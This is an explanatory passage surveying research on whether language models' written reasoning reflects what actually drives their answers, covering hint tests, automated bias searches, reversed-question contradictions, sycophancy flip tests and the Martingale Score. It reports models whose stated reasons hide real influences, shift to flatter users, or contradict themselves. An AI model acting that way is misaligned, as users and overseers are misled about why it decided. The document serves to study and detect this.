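In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) make the main objection to hint tests. They argue that reasoning that omits a hint can be incomplete without being unfaithful, since any readable text has to omit most of what happens inside a model. Many of the texts flagged by hint tests passed other tests of faithfulness, and a larger computing budget raised the share of texts that mentioned the hint to as much as 90% in some settings. They also found that an unmentioned hint can affect the answer through the written steps. The steps then help produce the answer, but the reader still doesn't know that a hint influenced them.

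### Finding influences that nobody planted

Hint tests detect only influences that the researchers chose in advance. In *Biases in the Blind Spot* (February 2026), Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues published a method that automatically searches for influences a model doesn't mention. They applied it to seven models making decisions about job interviews, loans and university admissions.

First, a language model reads 30 sample applications and suggests features that might affect the decision, such as religion or a formal writing style. For each feature, it writes two versions of many applications, one with the feature and the other without it or with its opposite. Another model rejects a feature if the two versions also differ in other ways. The model being tested then decides on both versions.

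Some decisions will flip by chance, so the program tests whether significantly more of them flip in one direction than in the other. It uses a stricter threshold when it tests more features. It also checks the stated reasoning in the responses where the decision flipped, and drops a feature if more than 30% of them cite it as a reason. The remaining features affect decisions, but the responses usually don't mention them.

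Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when the applicant belonged to a minority religion, but cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped. In two applications with identical finances, it called the applicant's debt an insurmountable concern in one and said the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the debt in the other. A judge who saw only one of these explanations could find it reasonable.

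The published significance level implies that about 350 of the 2,500 decisions flipped, roughly 220 in favour of the minority applicant and 130 against. The influence of religion is visible only in these totals. With so many flips in both directions, nobody can confidently attribute any single one to religion, including the pair the researchers use as their example.

Most effects in the study were between 2 and 6 points. In the hiring task, five of the seven models favoured women, and five favoured applicants whose names or affiliations were associated with Black Americans. Two models approved more loans when the application was written formally. Arcuschin and colleagues also tested the method by giving a model 40 secret biases and 40 that it was told to state openly. The method detected 34 of the secret biases and correctly dismissed all 40 open ones, an accuracy of 92.5%.

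The method can miss any influence that the first model doesn't suggest, and the two versions of an application may still differ in unintended ways. It also counts a feature as mentioned when a model only calls it irrelevant, though the feature can still influence that model's answer. Grok 4.1 Fast often called features irrelevant, which helps explain why it had few unmentioned biases. Some unmentioned influences are legitimate, so a person has to decide which are unfair.

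Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, start with an odd response and edit the prompt to find its cause. In 26 of 30 attempts, Gemma-3-27B said that a short piece of code produced whole numbers from 2 to 9, when the real range was 2 to 11. The code had inputs named "max" and "min". When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30 attempts. They judge an explanation by whether it predicts the effect of such edits, so it can be useful even if nobody knows what happened inside the model.

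### Comparing answers across conditions

Reversing a question can also reveal when a model's stated reasons differ from its real ones. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It answered no, saying that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina is in the southern. When they asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it again answered no in 63% of attempts. In the published example, it argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

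The first answer is a good argument, and only the second shows that the model applies its rule inconsistently. Across 4,834 pairs of questions, the rate of systematic contradictions ranged from 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning to 13.5% for GPT-4o-mini. The researchers believe that the models lean towards yes or no before they reason. They acknowledge that the wording of a question may instead change which facts a model recalls, although some evidence from inside the models favours their explanation.

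*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) compares the steps models wrote when they gave opposite answers to the same question under different conditions. All the models except GPT-4o usually wrote very similar steps and changed only what they named as the basis for the answer.

The same approach can test for flattery. *Design Sketches* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, proposes public "epistemic virtue evals", benchmarks that would rate models on qualities such as calibration, clarity and resistance to manipulation. Some would be flip tests, which present the same scenario twice but change which company or ideology holds a position. To test for sycophancy, evaluators would ask for a judgement that could flatter the user, then ask again with the flattering answer reversed. Forethought describes the design but has no results.

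Such a test could use the trial of a sleeping pill on 40 patients. One user says she has invested in the manufacturer, and another says he has bet against its shares. Both supply the same trial report and ask how likely the pill is to work. If the model's estimate is 75% for the first user and 55% for the second, it has changed by 20 percentage points because of what they want to hear. Both replies might still look sensible, since the model can stress the placebo group in one and the small number of patients in the other.

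Evaluators could test whether the model's standard of proof shifts between users by adding trials one at a time and recording when the model first calls the pill effective. It might need one trial for the investor who hopes that the pill works and three for the one who hopes that it fails. The users' messages must not contain evidence, so a doctor's report that the pill helped her patients would spoil the comparison. The model could still fairly advise more caution to someone with more to lose, as long as its estimate of the probability that the pill works stayed the same.

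A gap of 20 points shows that at least one estimate is wrong, but not which one. The evidence might justify 75%, 55% or neither. A model that told both users 75% would pass the test even if it had ignored a trial of 600 patients that found no benefit.

### Does the starting belief predict the change?

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, test whether models reason towards what they already believed. In probability theory, a martingale is a quantity whose expected future value equals its present value, and a rational person's beliefs should behave this way. Someone who is 60% sure of a claim, but expects to be 70% sure on average after more thought, already has reason to be 70% sure. So for any starting belief p, the expected change should be zero:

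E[later belief − starting belief | starting belief = p] = 0

To check this, the researchers collect a model's beliefs on many questions and fit a straight line:

change in belief = β₀ + β₁ × starting belief + error

The Martingale Score is the estimated slope, β₁. A positive score means higher starting beliefs tend to rise more, or fall less, than lower ones. An invented example with four questions shows the calculation.

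| Starting belief | Later belief | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.12 | −0.08 |
| 0.40 | 0.42 | +0.02 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 0.86 | +0.06 |

The average starting belief is 0.5 and the average change is 0. The slope is the sum of each starting belief's distance from its average times the matching change, divided by the sum of the squared distances:

(0.024 − 0.002 + 0 + 0.018) ÷ (0.09 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.09) = 0.04 ÷ 0.20 = 0.2

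A starting belief 10 points higher therefore predicts a change 2 points higher. A real test needs far more than four questions.

He and colleagues tested six models with three different prompts on forecasts, disputed opinions from a Reddit forum, and decisions about whether a conference should accept a paper. They used GPT-4o to estimate the belief expressed at each stage of the reasoning. With ordinary step-by-step reasoning, 51 of the 54 scores were positive. The scores averaged 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for papers and 0.103 for opinions. These figures are per reasoning step, so the effect can build up over a long answer.

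For forecasts, higher Martingale Scores went with lower accuracy. The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower Brier scores are better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. A Martingale Score of 0 corresponded to a Brier score slightly below 0.25, and a Martingale Score of 0.04 corresponded to a Brier score above 0.25, worse than always answering 50%.

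He and colleagues found this link by comparing combinations of model and prompt, so it is weaker evidence about any single answer. They state in the abstract that the link holds wherever right answers are available, but acknowledge in the limitations section that they did not demonstrate it for conference papers. They suggest that acceptance decisions are too noisy a standard. The models they tested are also from 2024 and 2025.

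A model that reasons well can also get a positive score if its initial forecasts are too cautious. Suppose 80% of the events it first rates at 60% happen, and only 20% of those it rates at 40%. Good reasoning would raise the first group of forecasts and lower the second, which would produce a high score and make the forecasts more accurate. The link between higher scores and worse forecasts suggests that this isn't the main explanation here, but it could be for another model.

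A perfect Martingale Score of zero can also be misleading, because a model that never changed its mind would get one whatever evidence it read. The score is therefore best reported with a measure of accuracy, but there may not be one for disputed opinions.

### When the origin of an argument matters

If a reader can check the whole argument, how the model produced it may not matter, just as anyone can check a mathematical proof without trusting its author. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) finds no consistent association between how unfaithful the reasoning is and whether the answer is correct.

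Few readers can check everything, though, and most treat a convincing argument as evidence that its conclusion is true. Whether it is evidence depends on how the model came to write it. Suppose a conclusion is as likely to be true as false, and a model produces a convincing case for 90% of true conclusions and 30% of false ones. Seeing a convincing case then raises the probability that the conclusion is true from 50% to 75%. But if the model first picks the answer the user wants and can argue equally well for either side, the probability stays at 50%, even though the text could be identical.

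How a model reached its answer also matters when it searched only for favourable evidence because the user seemed to hope for it. Accurate citations would not reveal that the search was one-sided.

Whether the written argument shows how the model reached its answer also matters when people use the stated reasons to predict or change what the model will do. For example, a rejected loan applicant who is told that her debts are too high may spend a year paying them off, even though the model would have approved her with the same debts if one sentence in her application had been different. Barez and colleagues examined 1,000 recent papers that use chains of thought and estimated that 21.7% depend on the reasoning accurately describing the model's computation, for example to diagnose its errors.
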